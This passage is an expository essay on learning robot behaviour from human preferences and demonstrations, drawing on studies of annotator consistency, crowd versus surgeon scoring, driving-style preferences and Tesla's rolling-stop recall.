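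Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to close the gap by getting people to choose as the software assumes they do. They used a similar game, in which a vehicle loses a point per move, gains one for a coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They taught participants these values and then changed how they asked for preferences. In one experiment, they displayed each clip's partial return or regret. In others, they trained people to work out one of these quantities, or just reworded the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

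| Change | Intended model | Did answers move towards it? | Did the software learn better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Displayed the quantity | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
| Trained people | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, then switched games | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, then switched games | Regret | No clear change | Yes |
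| Reworded the question | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, and the others had nine or ten. In a further test with chance events in the game, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider how good a position the vehicle ended up in. The wording instead moved answers significantly towards regret, which was not the intended model. So even a small change of wording can affect answers in ways researchers can't always predict.

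Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they don't seek to change what people value, only how they express it as a choice. This fairly describes their own experiments, because the game had a fixed points system that everyone had learned. When a new question helped the software recover those points more accurately from people's labels, it had corrected a mismatch between how people expressed their preferences and how the software interpreted them.

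Patients aren't given a scoring guide for how a robot should behave in a corridor. If researchers ask a patient which robot made the better decision, she may choose one that braked sensibly but ended up uncomfortably close. If they ask which robot she would rather meet, she may choose one that kept its distance by luck. Both answers can be sincere, and neither corrects the other. The researchers' choice of question determines whether they collect a judgement of the robot's skill or of her comfort.

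An interface corrects a label when it clears up an ambiguity or supplies a fact, and the person agrees that the new answer is what they meant. Telling people which consideration should count changes the label rather than correcting it, though that may still be a good idea. A company that wants to know what a careful operator would do probably should ask about decision-making, but it shouldn't report the result as what people prefer. The table also shows that labels that fit the model better aren't always more useful, since training people in partial return improved the fit but made the software learn worse.

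### Whether the annotator has a preference at all

Better cameras, information and questions will not help much if the annotator has no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is common in the data used to train chatbots. The paper draws on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that when people were asked some political questions again months later, their new answers were only weakly related to their old ones. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but gave an answer anyway, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whichever real considerations come to mind.

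The researchers looked for signs of this in two collections of text ratings. In one, an annotator rated the same exchange of hellos between a user and a chatbot three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In 44 cases, someone had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had selected the cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't apply to labels in general. Among all 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges rated by the same person, about 20% had ratings at least 15 points apart.

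In the other collection, 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be, on a scale from 0 to 100. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. If inconsistency were just random error, it would not push the average in one direction.

This shows that the verdicts depend heavily on which annotators the engineers keep, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained model. Consistency and severity could also be linked because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to vary their answers, and so looks very consistent.

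Robot labels are probably more stable in some respects. Annotators usually choose between two clips, so they don't have to remember what they meant by a rating of 50 last time. Many clips also show plain facts, such as a dropped cup. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one option is clearly better.

The few repeat tests with robots give mixed support to this. In *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021), four raters judged robots moving around people, and rated 200 of the samples twice. Their agreement with themselves was "almost perfect" on one question but generally lower on another, where people could differ about how a robot should move to reach its goal efficiently.

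Lyu and colleagues repeated ten pairs for each of the 42 people in their can-moving study. Participants with an ordinary interface gave the same answer 79% of the time. The rate was 89% for participants whose interface highlighted collisions and unusual movements, arranged the pairs in a helpful order, and gave feedback on consistency. The robot succeeded in every clip, so these comparisons were harder than choosing between a success and a failure. But the repeats came within a single session, so people may have remembered their earlier choices.

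A longer gap between judgements might reveal more inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same chatbot answers again after three days and favoured the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one answer only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases, little better than chance. The group was small and judged text, but robot annotators often face close comparisons too, especially once a policy is competent.

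Some people may find several robot behaviours equally good. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) showed ten people images of everyday scenes and asked what a robot should do, giving five reasonable options each time. Participants could pick more than one option if they liked them equally, and they picked 2.24 on average. If the researchers had required a single answer, many labels would have shown a preference that the participant didn't have.

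Annotators with no real preference can distort the results in different ways, depending on how they choose. Suppose 60% of annotators have a settled view of the corridor, and four in five of those want the robot to wait. If the other 40% choose at random, 68% of all the labels favour waiting. That understates the preference for waiting, but most labels still favour it. If the other 40% all pick the brisker clip because it looks more competent, only 48% of the labels favour waiting, and a robot that maximises the resulting score would pass the patient every time.

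Repeating questions would catch annotators who choose at random, but not those who always pick the faster clip. It also wouldn't reveal that two consistent annotators mean different things by "better". Annotators can also change their standards for good reason. Torne and colleagues found that as a robot improved at folding shorts, annotators who could name their own criteria paid less attention to the overall fold and more to wrinkles and final alignment. Engineers who pool early and late labels as "better" will therefore mix two standards.

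An experienced operator is more likely than an annotator to have a settled view on routine matters, such as how early to brake. But his view may be no more settled than the annotator's on questions his work has never raised, such as whether the robot should announce itself to a patient who seems to be asleep.

### What the annotator stands to lose

An annotator who approves a robot's close pass loses nothing if a patient later falls. People with nothing at risk may choose more carelessly, but there is little evidence on this. None of the experiments by Lyu, Dandekar, Hatgis-Kessell and their colleagues varied what the annotators stood to lose from a robot behaving badly.

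The nearest evidence is about people who expect their answers to influence a machine, rather than people who will have to live with it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and others, from 2024 and 2025, which found that annotators often change their answers when they believe these will shape a learning system. They sometimes override their own judgement to teach the system a norm they consider desirable. This may bring them closer to a careful operator, who also has to think about what the robot ought to do.

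Lyu and colleagues provide some evidence about motivation. One of their first 12 participants called the work "incredibly tedious", and three wanted feedback on how they were doing or whether the robot was improving, but got none. In the later study, people with the more helpful interface found the work less boring and more rewarding, and were more consistent. Because the interface changed several things at once, the study can't show that feedback made the difference. The feedback was also about participants' consistency, not about what happened to anyone who met the robot.

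Having something at stake could also make a judge worse, as it does when blame or delivery targets distort an operator's choices. An annotator paid a flat fee faces neither pressure, so they have one less reason to take care but also fewer reasons to be unfair to the patient.

A hospital could test which effect is larger by showing the same corridor clips to two groups of its office staff and truthfully telling one group that a robot trained on their labels would start work in their building the following month. If the two groups chose alike, the hospital could worry less about detached annotators. If they didn't, it would still need to find out whether the group told about the robot had been more careful or had just asked for more room for themselves.

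## How well do annotators agree with skilled operators when the two are compared?

Researchers have rarely asked annotators and skilled operators to judge the same robot behaviour. One large project on mobile robots comes close, since its annotators compared the operator's path with other possible paths. There is more evidence from surgery, because many surgeons now operate through a robot and hospitals want a cheaper way to assess their skill.

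### The operator's path against three others

*CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026) uses SCAND, a collection of recordings in which people steered mobile robots by remote control to demonstrate socially acceptable driving. For each of 187,920 camera images, the researchers drew the path the operator took next and added three alternatives. Two were the operator's path rotated to the left and to the right. For the third, an annotator said whether the robot should favour one side, and software drew a longer or shorter path in that direction.

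Eight annotators then compared the paths in pairs, with both paths drawn on the same still image. They picked the safer or more appropriate one, considering obstacles, people nearby and progress towards the goal. Four paths make six pairs, so the full set contains about 1.13 million comparisons. Two annotators labelled each scene, and they gave the same answer 79.3% of the time. They could also answer "both bad" or "no preference", which made agreement by chance less likely. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.72, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

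Seneviratne and colleagues report that the annotators sometimes picked a better path than the operator's. They trained three navigation policies on the annotators' choices in two ways. In the first, the policy learned to copy whichever path won the most comparisons in each scene. In the second, they fitted a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula and trained the policy to plan paths that scored well. On recordings kept back for testing, the first method cut near-collisions by an average of 49.7% and the second by 53.1%. They counted a near-collision whenever a planned path left less room beside an obstacle than the robot's width.

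Gains that large would suggest that annotators and operators often disagree, if the policies used for comparison had learned from the operators' paths. The current version of the paper describes them that way, but an earlier version reports the same near-collision counts for policies that had not yet had this extra training. If the earlier description is right, some of the gain may come from practice on similar scenes rather than from the annotators' judgement.

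The researchers also ran 135 trials on a four-legged robot among fixed obstacles and moving people. Copying the annotators' favourite paths raised the share of runs that reached the goal by 28.9 percentage points, and training on the reward model raised it by 35.6. Collisions and safety interventions fell by 46.4% and 80.1%. These results matter more than the tests on recordings because almost everyone would agree that a robot does better when it reaches its goal without hitting anyone.

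The earlier version reports its trial results by setting, and they are uneven. In a narrow passage between desks, with two people walking towards the robot, one policy's success rate rose from 0% to 100% and another's fell from 40% to 20%. All the rates are multiples of 20%, which suggests only five runs per condition, so one lucky run could change a rate by 20 points.

That version also describes a disagreement that is relevant to the hospital corridor. The operators very rarely stopped the robot in the recordings, but annotators often chose stopping, especially in crowded or ambiguous scenes. The trained robots then sometimes stopped and waited for people in tight spaces. So annotators can be more cautious than operators, although earlier sections gave several reasons to expect the opposite. An operator might have kept moving because he could see that a pedestrian was about to step aside,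 or because he was impatient.

We can't tell which from the study, because the operators never judged the four paths. They produced one path each with a joystick, and the researchers note that such paths can reflect noisy controls, delays and poor decisions as well as intentions. An operator shown his own recording might have agreed that the annotator's path was better. When several paths had equal wins, the software ranked the one based on an annotator's suggestion first and the operator's second, which put the operator at a slight disadvantage. The project shows that annotators' choices can make a robot safer, but careful operators would need to judge the same paths to show whether they would have made the same choices.

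### Crowds and surgeons scoring the same videos

In robotic surgery, the surgeon controls the robot's instruments by hand from a console, so experienced surgeons are skilled operators. Researchers have asked both experienced surgeons and untrained crowd workers to score the same videos of people operating the robot. Comparing their scores is a way to test whether outsiders can recognise skilled operation on video. We can learn little from them about what a robot should do on its own, because a person is controlling the robot in every video.

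Many of these studies use the Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills (GEARS). A common version has five parts: depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency, sensitivity to force, and control of the robot. Each is scored from 1 to 5, so totals range from 5 to 25.

Early results favoured crowd scoring. White, Kowalewski and colleagues concluded in *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skill* that it was a valid way to tell skill levels apart on basic robotic tasks. A systematic review, *Crowdsourcing in health and medical research*, covered 17 studies of surgical skill, and in 16 of them the crowd's evaluations were effective compared with experts'. However, the review rated the evidence that crowd and expert scores correlate as low in quality, though it found better evidence that crowds are faster.

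Crowd workers also agreed with surgeons when rating practising surgeons. In *Measuring to Improve*, Ghani, Miller and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers and other surgeons review 76 clips of robotic prostate removals by 12 surgeons in Michigan. The two groups' scores correlated closely, especially for the weaker videos, and both groups ranked the lowest-scoring surgeons in the same order. The study had no data on how the patients fared, so it couldn't show whether either group's scores predicted a good operation.

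A Danish experiment got a very different result. In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023) recruited 149 volunteers with a median age of 65 from a patient panel. The volunteers and two experienced surgeons scored 45 five-minute videos of simulated prostate removals. Five of the 15 people operating in the videos were trainees who had never performed robotic surgery, five were experienced in other robotic operations, and five specialised in this one.

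The two surgeons could tell the trainees from the specialists, but couldn't distinguish either group from the middle one. The volunteers could tell trainees from specialists in only one of three steps of the operation. A volunteer's score differed from the surgeons' average by nearly six points on the 5-to-25 scale. Scores from the 25 volunteers with healthcare training were slightly further from the surgeons' scores than those of the other volunteers.

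The volunteers also said whether they would trust the doctor in each video to operate on them with a robot. They said yes for 49% of the trainees' videos, 52% of the middle group's and 52% of the specialists'.

Olsen and colleagues suggest that the tasks in earlier studies were simpler and the gap between beginners and experts was unrealistically wide. They also trained their two surgeons to use the scale in the same way, but only explained it to the volunteers. Some of the disagreement could therefore be about what deserves a 3 or a 4. This can't explain the answers about trust, which didn't involve the scale.

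### Checking the scores against blood loss

*Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy* (Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues, 2023) compared experts' and crowd workers' scores with what happened in the operation. The surgeons in the videos removed part of the oesophagus through small incisions, which is a long and difficult procedure. The researchers cut videos of eight operations into 64 clips. Two experts and more than 30 crowd workers scored each clip from 4 to 20 on a scale similar to GEARS. The experts also scored the full videos with a detailed checklist for this operation.

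| | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average clip score | 14.34 | 14.34 |
| Lowest and highest clip score | 7.50 and 19.50 | 12.84 and 15.63 |
| Correlation with the patient's blood loss | −0.81 | −0.39 |
| Correlation with the detailed checklist | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Correlation with the surgical team's experience | −0.09 | 0.29 |

The two groups gave the same average score to two decimal places but disagreed about individual clips. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if the scores matched perfectly, was 0.18 for single clips and 0.42 for whole operations. The second figure is based on only eight operations, so it is too uncertain to mean much.

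The crowd's average scores lay in a narrow band, the lowest being 12.84. Averaging 30 people's scores brings the results closer together than averaging two people's, because individual extremes cancel out. But if the crowd workers had recognised the worst clips as bad, those clips would still have averaged clearly lower than that.

The experts tended to give lower scores to operations with heavier bleeding, and this link was weaker for the crowd. That favours the experts, though there were only eight operations, some patients bleed more for reasons unrelated to skill, and seeing a lot of blood may itself lead a rater to give a lower score. The correlation with the checklist also partly reflects the experts' consistency, since they gave both sets of scores. Neither group's scores were closely related to how many such operations the team had performed, so it would be wrong to treat the experts'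 scores as simply correct.

The crowd had a large practical advantage in speed. It finished 1,984 clip ratings in under two days, while the nine experts took three and a half months to rate their clips and full videos.

### How far experts agree with one another

Disagreement between experts limits how closely anyone else can match them. In the Danish study, the two surgeons' scores had a reliability of 0.61, which Olsen and colleagues call moderate. One surgeon tended to score several points lower than the other, even though they had practised together beforehand.

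A standard formula gives the highest correlation we should expect between two sets of scores when both contain random error:

highest correlation = √(reliability of experts × reliability of annotators)

If the experts' scores have a reliability of 0.61 and the annotators make no random errors, the highest correlation to expect between the two is √0.61, or about 0.78. If the annotators' reliability is 0.9, the limit falls to about 0.74. An annotator panel that correlated with these two surgeons at 0.7 would therefore be close to the limit, and engineers who required 0.9 would be setting a standard that even a perfect expert couldn't meet.

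The formula assumes that the two groups' errors are unrelated. If surgeons and crowd workers both gave too much credit for speed, for example, their scores could correlate more strongly than the limit allows, and the extra agreement would come from shared mistakes.

How researchers count answers can also make agreement look higher. Seneviratne and colleagues found that their reward model favoured the annotators' choice in 87.7% of validation pairs, although two annotators gave the same answer only 79.3% of the time. The model could exceed the annotators' own rate of agreement because the researchers had removed the pairs marked "both bad" or "no preference", which left it with an easier set.

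High agreement within a crowd doesn't guarantee that its scores distinguish trainees from practising surgeons. For *Evaluating the evaluators* (2025), Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues sent 70 videos of robotic gallbladder and hernia operations by 48 surgeons to C-SATS, a company that sells assessments of surgical skill. The company reported reliability above 0.9 between its reviewers, but didn't release the data. Its average scores for trainees and practising surgeons were almost identical, at 20.21 and 20.25 for gallbladder operations and 20.45 and 20.46 for hernia operations.

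Crowd scores rose with the number of operations a surgeon had done, mainly among practising surgeons with more than 50. Among surgeons with fewer, who most need the feedback, there was no clear relationship. No expert scored the same videos, so the senior trainees may have been about as good as the practising surgeons. Participants also supplied their own videos and could have picked ones that went well. Laverty and colleagues still conclude that the crowd scores couldn't separate novices from experts.

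### Why a high correlation can hide the dangerous cases

A robot designer might be happy to find that annotators' scores correlated with a careful operator's at 0.9. The correlation depends mostly on ordinary rollouts, though, because there are so many of them. In this invented example, an operator and an annotator score 100 corridor rollouts from 1 to 10:

| What the robot does | Rollouts | Operator's score | Annotator's score |
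|---|---|---|---|
| Passes smoothly with plenty of room | 50 | 9 | 9 |
| Gets past safely but clumsily | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| Gets stuck and delivers nothing | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Passes smoothly, too fast to stop if the patient stumbles | 2 | 1 | 9 |

The annotator and the operator agree exactly on 98 rollouts, and the correlation over all 100 is about 0.91. The result would look even better if the annotator compared the rollouts in pairs, because the two would judge 96% of the 4,950 possible pairs the same way. Yet the annotator missed both dangerous passes and gave them top marks.

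Training a robot on the annotator's scores would not discourage the fast pass, and would encourage it if the hospital also rewarded quick deliveries. Even at the original rate of 2%, a robot that met 200 people a day would make four fast passes daily.

Whether real annotators make this mistake depends on whether they can see the danger. The Michigan study is mildly reassuring, because the crowd and the surgeons agreed best about the weakest performers. But a weak surgeon gives viewers many chances to notice problems, while a good driver may make a single dangerous pass. The oesophagus study is more worrying, because experts gave some clips very low scores and none of the crowd's average scores were comparably low.

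Researchers can look for the problem by reporting agreement separately on the cases that operators call dangerous. They would need to collect those cases on purpose, because finding 30 dangerous clips by chance would take about 1,500 rollouts at the rate in the table. Even if annotators caught the danger in all 30, they could still be missing up to about 10% of such cases, at 95% confidence.

### People in the encounter and people watching it

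Most of these comparisons also leave out patients and passers-by. A few studies have examined whether watching a robot gives the same impression as meeting one, and for simple encounters it often seems to. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019) describes an experiment by Woods and colleagues, who found strong general agreement between people's reactions to a real robot approaching them and to a robot approaching on video.

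The same researchers warned about encounters in which each side responds to the other, citing evidence that babies happily interact with their mothers over live video but get distressed by a recording, because the mother no longer reacts to them. An adult in the hospital corridor can step aside to see whether the robot responds, but someone watching the recording can't.

In *More than Chit-Chat* (2024), researchers had people talk with two versions of a small-talk robot, then showed online viewers recordings of five of these participants. The viewers rated the newer version as more natural, responsive, casual and human-like. They also raised concerns similar to the participants', such as the content of particular replies and the robot's body. This is encouraging for comparing two designs, but it doesn't show whether a viewer and a participant would agree about a single awkward moment in a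 conversation.

Some researchers ask viewers to imagine the position of the person interacting with the robot. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026), 40 online participants in each of two phases watched 20 videos, filmed from above, of a person following a robot. They rated how competent they thought that person found the robot. These ratings are still guesses, and their accuracy can be checked only against the follower's own ratings.

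*Vid2Real HRI* (2024), which tries to bring online video studies closer to real settings, includes a more modest check, in which viewers say whether the person in the video responded to the robot as they would have. If a viewer says no, researchers at least know that the encounter would have gone differently for that viewer.

### Household and factory robots

Very few studies seem to have directly compared annotators with skilled operators for household and factory robots. None of the robot-arm projects described earlier reports such a comparison. Liu and colleagues did not compare their experts' scores with the operators' own opinions, and no outside annotators judged the comparisons made by the university network's evaluators.

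Surgery is an imperfect substitute for household and factory work. A layperson can see that a robot has dropped a cup but may not know what a well-handled blood vessel looks like, so annotators would probably agree with operators more often about household chores than about surgery. The early surgical studies support this to some extent, since crowds did best on simple tasks. But some of what matters in household and factory work, such as contact force, doesn't show on video either.

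The university network could run a useful test fairly cheaply by showing online workers recordings of its comparisons and asking them to choose. Researchers could then use the original evaluators' written reasons to see what the workers had missed. This would still compare the workers only with robotics researchers at a laboratory table. Someone studying a factory or a home would have to find people who run the robots there and ask them about the same clips.

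## Do people want robots to act as they act themselves?

A company that wants its robot to behave like its best operators could skip the video comparisons and copy what those operators do. This gives the operators what they want only if they want the robot to act as they do. Engineers working on self-driving cars have often assumed that drivers want this, but the few studies that have tested the assumption suggest that many people want something different.

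### Riding with your own driving

For *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu, Yang and colleagues had 15 students drive in a simulator and then brought them back as passengers. In the first session, each student sat at a steering wheel in front of a projection screen and drove a 9.6-mile course with 14 tasks, such as joining an expressway and turning left at a light.

In the second session, the simulated car drove itself through six of those tasks, which the researchers combined into four tests. Students experienced four driving styles in each test: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another student's and their own. The researchers didn't tell them that one style was theirs, and made it harder to recognise by changing the scenery and smoothing out the wobbles caused by the simulator's sensitive steering.

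The students rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers separately calculated how defensive each style was from measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed of a turn.

On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). But in each test, between 80% and 93% of them preferred the style they thought was closest to their own. They were often wrong about which style that was, as between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own driving. This was still better than chance, since guessing at random among four styles would fail about 75% of the time. One student, riding with a recording of their own driving, said the car left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

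Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But the students gave both ratings in the same interview, so they may have decided which style they liked and then assumed it was theirs. Either way, a car that copied their recorded driving would often have driven in a way they didn't choose.

The evidence for the shift towards defensive driving is weaker than the headline result suggests. Six of the 15 students preferred their own style in every test, and the difference was significant in only two of the four tests. In one of the other two, several students had left more room than even the defensive car did, and the average preference was for driving more aggressive than their own. The overall statistical analysis also treated about 60 choices as independent, although they came from 15 people. The simulator didn't move, so the students couldn't feel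 the car brake or corner.

A survey at Florida Atlantic University covered far more people but relied on self-reports. In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian asked 352 people how they drove, then how they would want a self-driving car to drive them. They scored each answer 0 if it was cautious, 0.5 if moderate and 1 if aggressive, and averaged the six questions about people's own driving separately from the six about the self-driving car.

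| Group | Own driving | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.482 | 0.381 |
| Women | 0.470 | 0.336 |
| Men | 0.497 | 0.439 |

The overall gap of 0.10 is fairly small. If everyone had answered just one of the six questions one step more mildly, the gap would have been 0.08.

Among people who said they trusted self-driving cars, the gap between how they drove and how they wanted the car to drive was not significant. Craig and Nojoumian conclude that these people want a car that drives as they do. That goes a little too far, because the test could have missed a small difference, but the result suggests that some of the caution comes from distrust of the machine. If so, people's preferences might move closer to their own driving as they got used to the cars, and a company that fixed the driving style based on early surveys would end up annoying its customers.

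The students in one study preferred what they took to be their own style, while the survey respondents in the other wanted something milder than the driving they described. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. The survey asked about specific habits, such as whether people usually drove more than 5 mph over the limit on the highway, and people can know that they speed without wanting to ride in a car that does.

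### Smoother than the demonstrator

Studies of robot arms found a similar result for a different reason. *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for Learning from Demonstration* (Hertel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies, one with 10 people and one with 20. In the larger study, people used an interface to explore different ways for the robot to carry out several tasks. The software offered options that balanced competing aims, so improving a movement in one respect would make it worse in another.

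According to a press release from the publisher, ELSP, a person demonstrated a household task, such as putting a dish in a dishwasher, and the robot adjusted its version over several rounds until it had estimated what that person liked. The person then demonstrated another task, such as closing the dishwasher, and the robot tried to reuse what it had learned.

Preferences differed between people and between tasks, which limited how much the robot could reuse. The clearest common trend was that people wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had in their demonstrations. The researchers conclude that people "do not perform demonstrations according to their preferences". The studies were small and covered only short tasks with a single arm, but the conclusion is plausible. Newcomers to a robot often pause, fiddle with the controls or overshoot and come back, and few of them would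 want the robot to do the same.

What engineers should do about the gap depends on its cause. A person who moves a robot arm jerkily probably can't do any better, so smoothing the recording brings it closer to what he was trying to do. But the student drivers could easily have left more room. They may have wanted a gentler ride because they were no longer in control, and Basu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people in that position preferred lower speeds. Nothing was wrong with the recorded driving, because the students liked to drive that way and wanted a different style only as passengers.

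None of these studies tested people who operate robots for a living. A remote operator in a hospital doesn't become a passenger when the robot takes over, so he wouldn't have that reason to want gentler behaviour. But he may still misjudge how he drives, and a joystick may keep him from driving as he would like. Even if he had better controls and understood his own driving better, engineers couldn't learn from his recorded driving whether a patient in the corridor wants the robot to behave differently.

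### One habit, several explanations

Suppose a driver rolls through the stop sign near his house at walking pace every morning, when the junction is empty. An engineer who wants to know how he would like his car to handle the junction could explain his behaviour in several ways:

| What he wants | How he acts on it | What a car serving that wish would do |
|---|---|---|
| To save a few seconds when the road is clear | Well | Roll through |
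| To stop at every sign | Badly, because he is half asleep | Stop |
| Nothing in particular | He has a habit | Either |
| To spend as long as possible at the sign | As badly as he can | Stop and stay there |

The last explanation is absurd, but it fits his driving as well as the others do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this problem into a mathematical result. They describe a person with two components. A reward function, R, gives the value to that person of each action in each situation. A planner, p, turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. If π stands for the behaviour, then:

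p(R) = π

An observer sees only a person's behaviour, π, and can't work out from it what the person values. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner (a way of turning values into behaviour) that connects the two, even if it is one that produces the same behaviour whatever the person values. More observation can't reveal which reward function is the right one, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict everything the person will do.

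Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this would favour the wrong explanations of a person's behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. "He values doing exactly what he does, and does it perfectly" and "he values nothing and acts from habit" both need hardly any code beyond a description of his behaviour. A realistic explanation has to include how his attention varies and which mistakes he makes, so its program is probably longer.

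That last step is a conjecture, which the paper supports with examples from psychology, and the results also depend on a sensible choice of programming language. But one part of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. Both halves of any explanation can be reversed, so that the person wants the opposite and reliably chooses the worst way to get it. The behaviour stays the same and the program gets barely any longer, so simplicity can't distinguish a sensible account of the driver from the one in which he wants to stay at the sign.

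The engineer therefore has to add an assumption about what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. The Bradley–Terry formula already contains one, since it treats people's errors as random. Suppose the driver rolls through on 80 mornings out of 100. As with the eight-to-two vote about the corridor, the formula puts rolling ahead of stopping by about 1.39. Now suppose that habit also pushes him towards rolling, with a strength of h:

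P(rolls) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_roll − r_stop + h)))

From the 100 mornings, the engineer can learn that r_roll − r_stop + h is about 1.39, but not how much of that comes from the driver's preference and how much from h. If h is 0, the driver prefers rolling by 1.39. If h is 2, he prefers stopping by 0.61 and is failing to do it.

Asking the driver would help, but his answer is also behaviour, as is any preference label. He might say he would rather stop because that answer sounds better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which even the order of the questions affected what people reported about their own values. So they don't accept that a person's own judgement of his mistakes solves the problem.

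In practice, though, people often agree about one another's mistakes, which the paper takes as evidence that they share many of these assumptions. The proof means that engineers can't avoid making a judgement of this kind, but it doesn't mean that all such judgements are equally good. If the driver says he knows he should stop and is just half asleep at that hour, almost everyone will treat rolling through as a lapse. It is harder to judge a driver who says he looked both ways, saw nobody and meant to roll through.

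### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla built that driver's reasoning into a product. In October 2020, it gave some users of Full Self-Driving (Beta), its driver-assistance software, an option named "rolling stop". NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), a form that Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, sets out how it worked. The car could pass through a junction where all traffic has to stop without stopping first, at up to 5.6 mph (about 2.5 metres per second), if it met seven conditions:

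1. The setting was on.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It had detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It had detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It had enough visibility.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Otherwise the car came to a complete stop.

Tesla met the regulator, NHTSA, twice in January 2022. The day after the second meeting, it decided to recall 53,822 vehicles and use a software update to disable the option that let them roll through stop signs. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the option. NHTSA (2022) warned in its acknowledgement of the recall that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, called the option a safety defect, although it had worked as designed. Motor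 Authority, a car news site, noted that rolling through a stop sign is illegal in most states.

Tesla's engineers had designed this behaviour, so the software didn't learn it from recorded driving. Plenty of drivers roll through stop signs when nothing is coming. For some owners who had the option switched on, the car probably drove as they did and as they wanted it to, but the behaviour was still unacceptable.

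The case for the option was reasonable, because its conditions resemble the checks a sensible driver would make before rolling through, and a car at that speed can stop in a very short distance. But conditions 4 and 5 depend on the car having detected everyone nearby. A complete stop gives the car, or the driver supervising it, more time to notice a child it missed, and shows the child that the car has given way. The rule protects people when a driver is wrongly sure the junction is clear, so a driver's confidence is poor evidence that he can safely skip the stop.

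A driving record doesn't show whether rolling through a stop sign was a mistake, but the law treats it as one, whatever the driver was trying to do. Britain's draft safety principles apply the same assumption before the data is collected, by saying that developers should use drivers who follow traffic rules. Neither the law nor the principles show what drivers prefer, but a company can at least use them to identify which recordings to leave out.

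Removing the option did not fully solve the problem. A year later, Fortune (2023) reported a recall of all 362,758 vehicles with the beta software. The regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour at junctions again included failing to stop completely.

### What a demonstration can show

Recorded behaviour can still contain information that preference labels miss. *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning with Human Preferences* (2023) starts from the observation that people guide a robot arm differently partly because their preferences differ, including how large a safety margin they like. Its method learns those preferences from people physically moving the arm. For example, someone who always carries a full cup the long way round a laptop probably does so on purpose, but might never think to mention it.

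Combining the two kinds of data can also work better than using one. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), 500 simulated people each taught a simulated robot arm with one demonstration and then ten comparisons. The robot learned more from both together than from the demonstration alone.

The same experiments included an older method that also combined demonstrations and comparisons, but had to be given the relevant features of the task in advance. Without one of the three features, it performed worse as people answered more questions, because it attributed every answer to the other two. Similarly, hospital software that doesn't measure a robot's distance from people could interpret patients' wish for more space as a preference for slow robots.

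A demonstration can also show how much the demonstrator thought was at stake. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, start from the problem that people steer round a table they might scratch in much the same way as a colleague they might injure. Software can't tell from the route alone which accident would be worse. But people usually slow down and take more care when the danger is serious, and Hanslope and Aitchison propose using that care as evidence.

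They tested the idea in a game on a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one edge. The player chooses a direction and a level of care, c. The move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−c), and otherwise in a random direction. The player loses points in proportion to c.

A simplified version shows how a player's care reveals how big they think a danger is. Suppose each level of care takes 1 point off the player's score, and every slip sends the player over the cliff and takes off L points. Raising care from level 5 to level 6 cuts the chance of a slip from 1/32 to 1/64. This saves L/64 points on average, which is worthwhile if L is more than 64. Going on to level 7 saves only another L/128, which is worthwhile if L is more than 128. So a sensible player who stops at level 6 must think the fall would lose them between 64 and 128 points. One who stops at level 3 must think it would lose them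 between 8 and 16, even though both players could take the same route.

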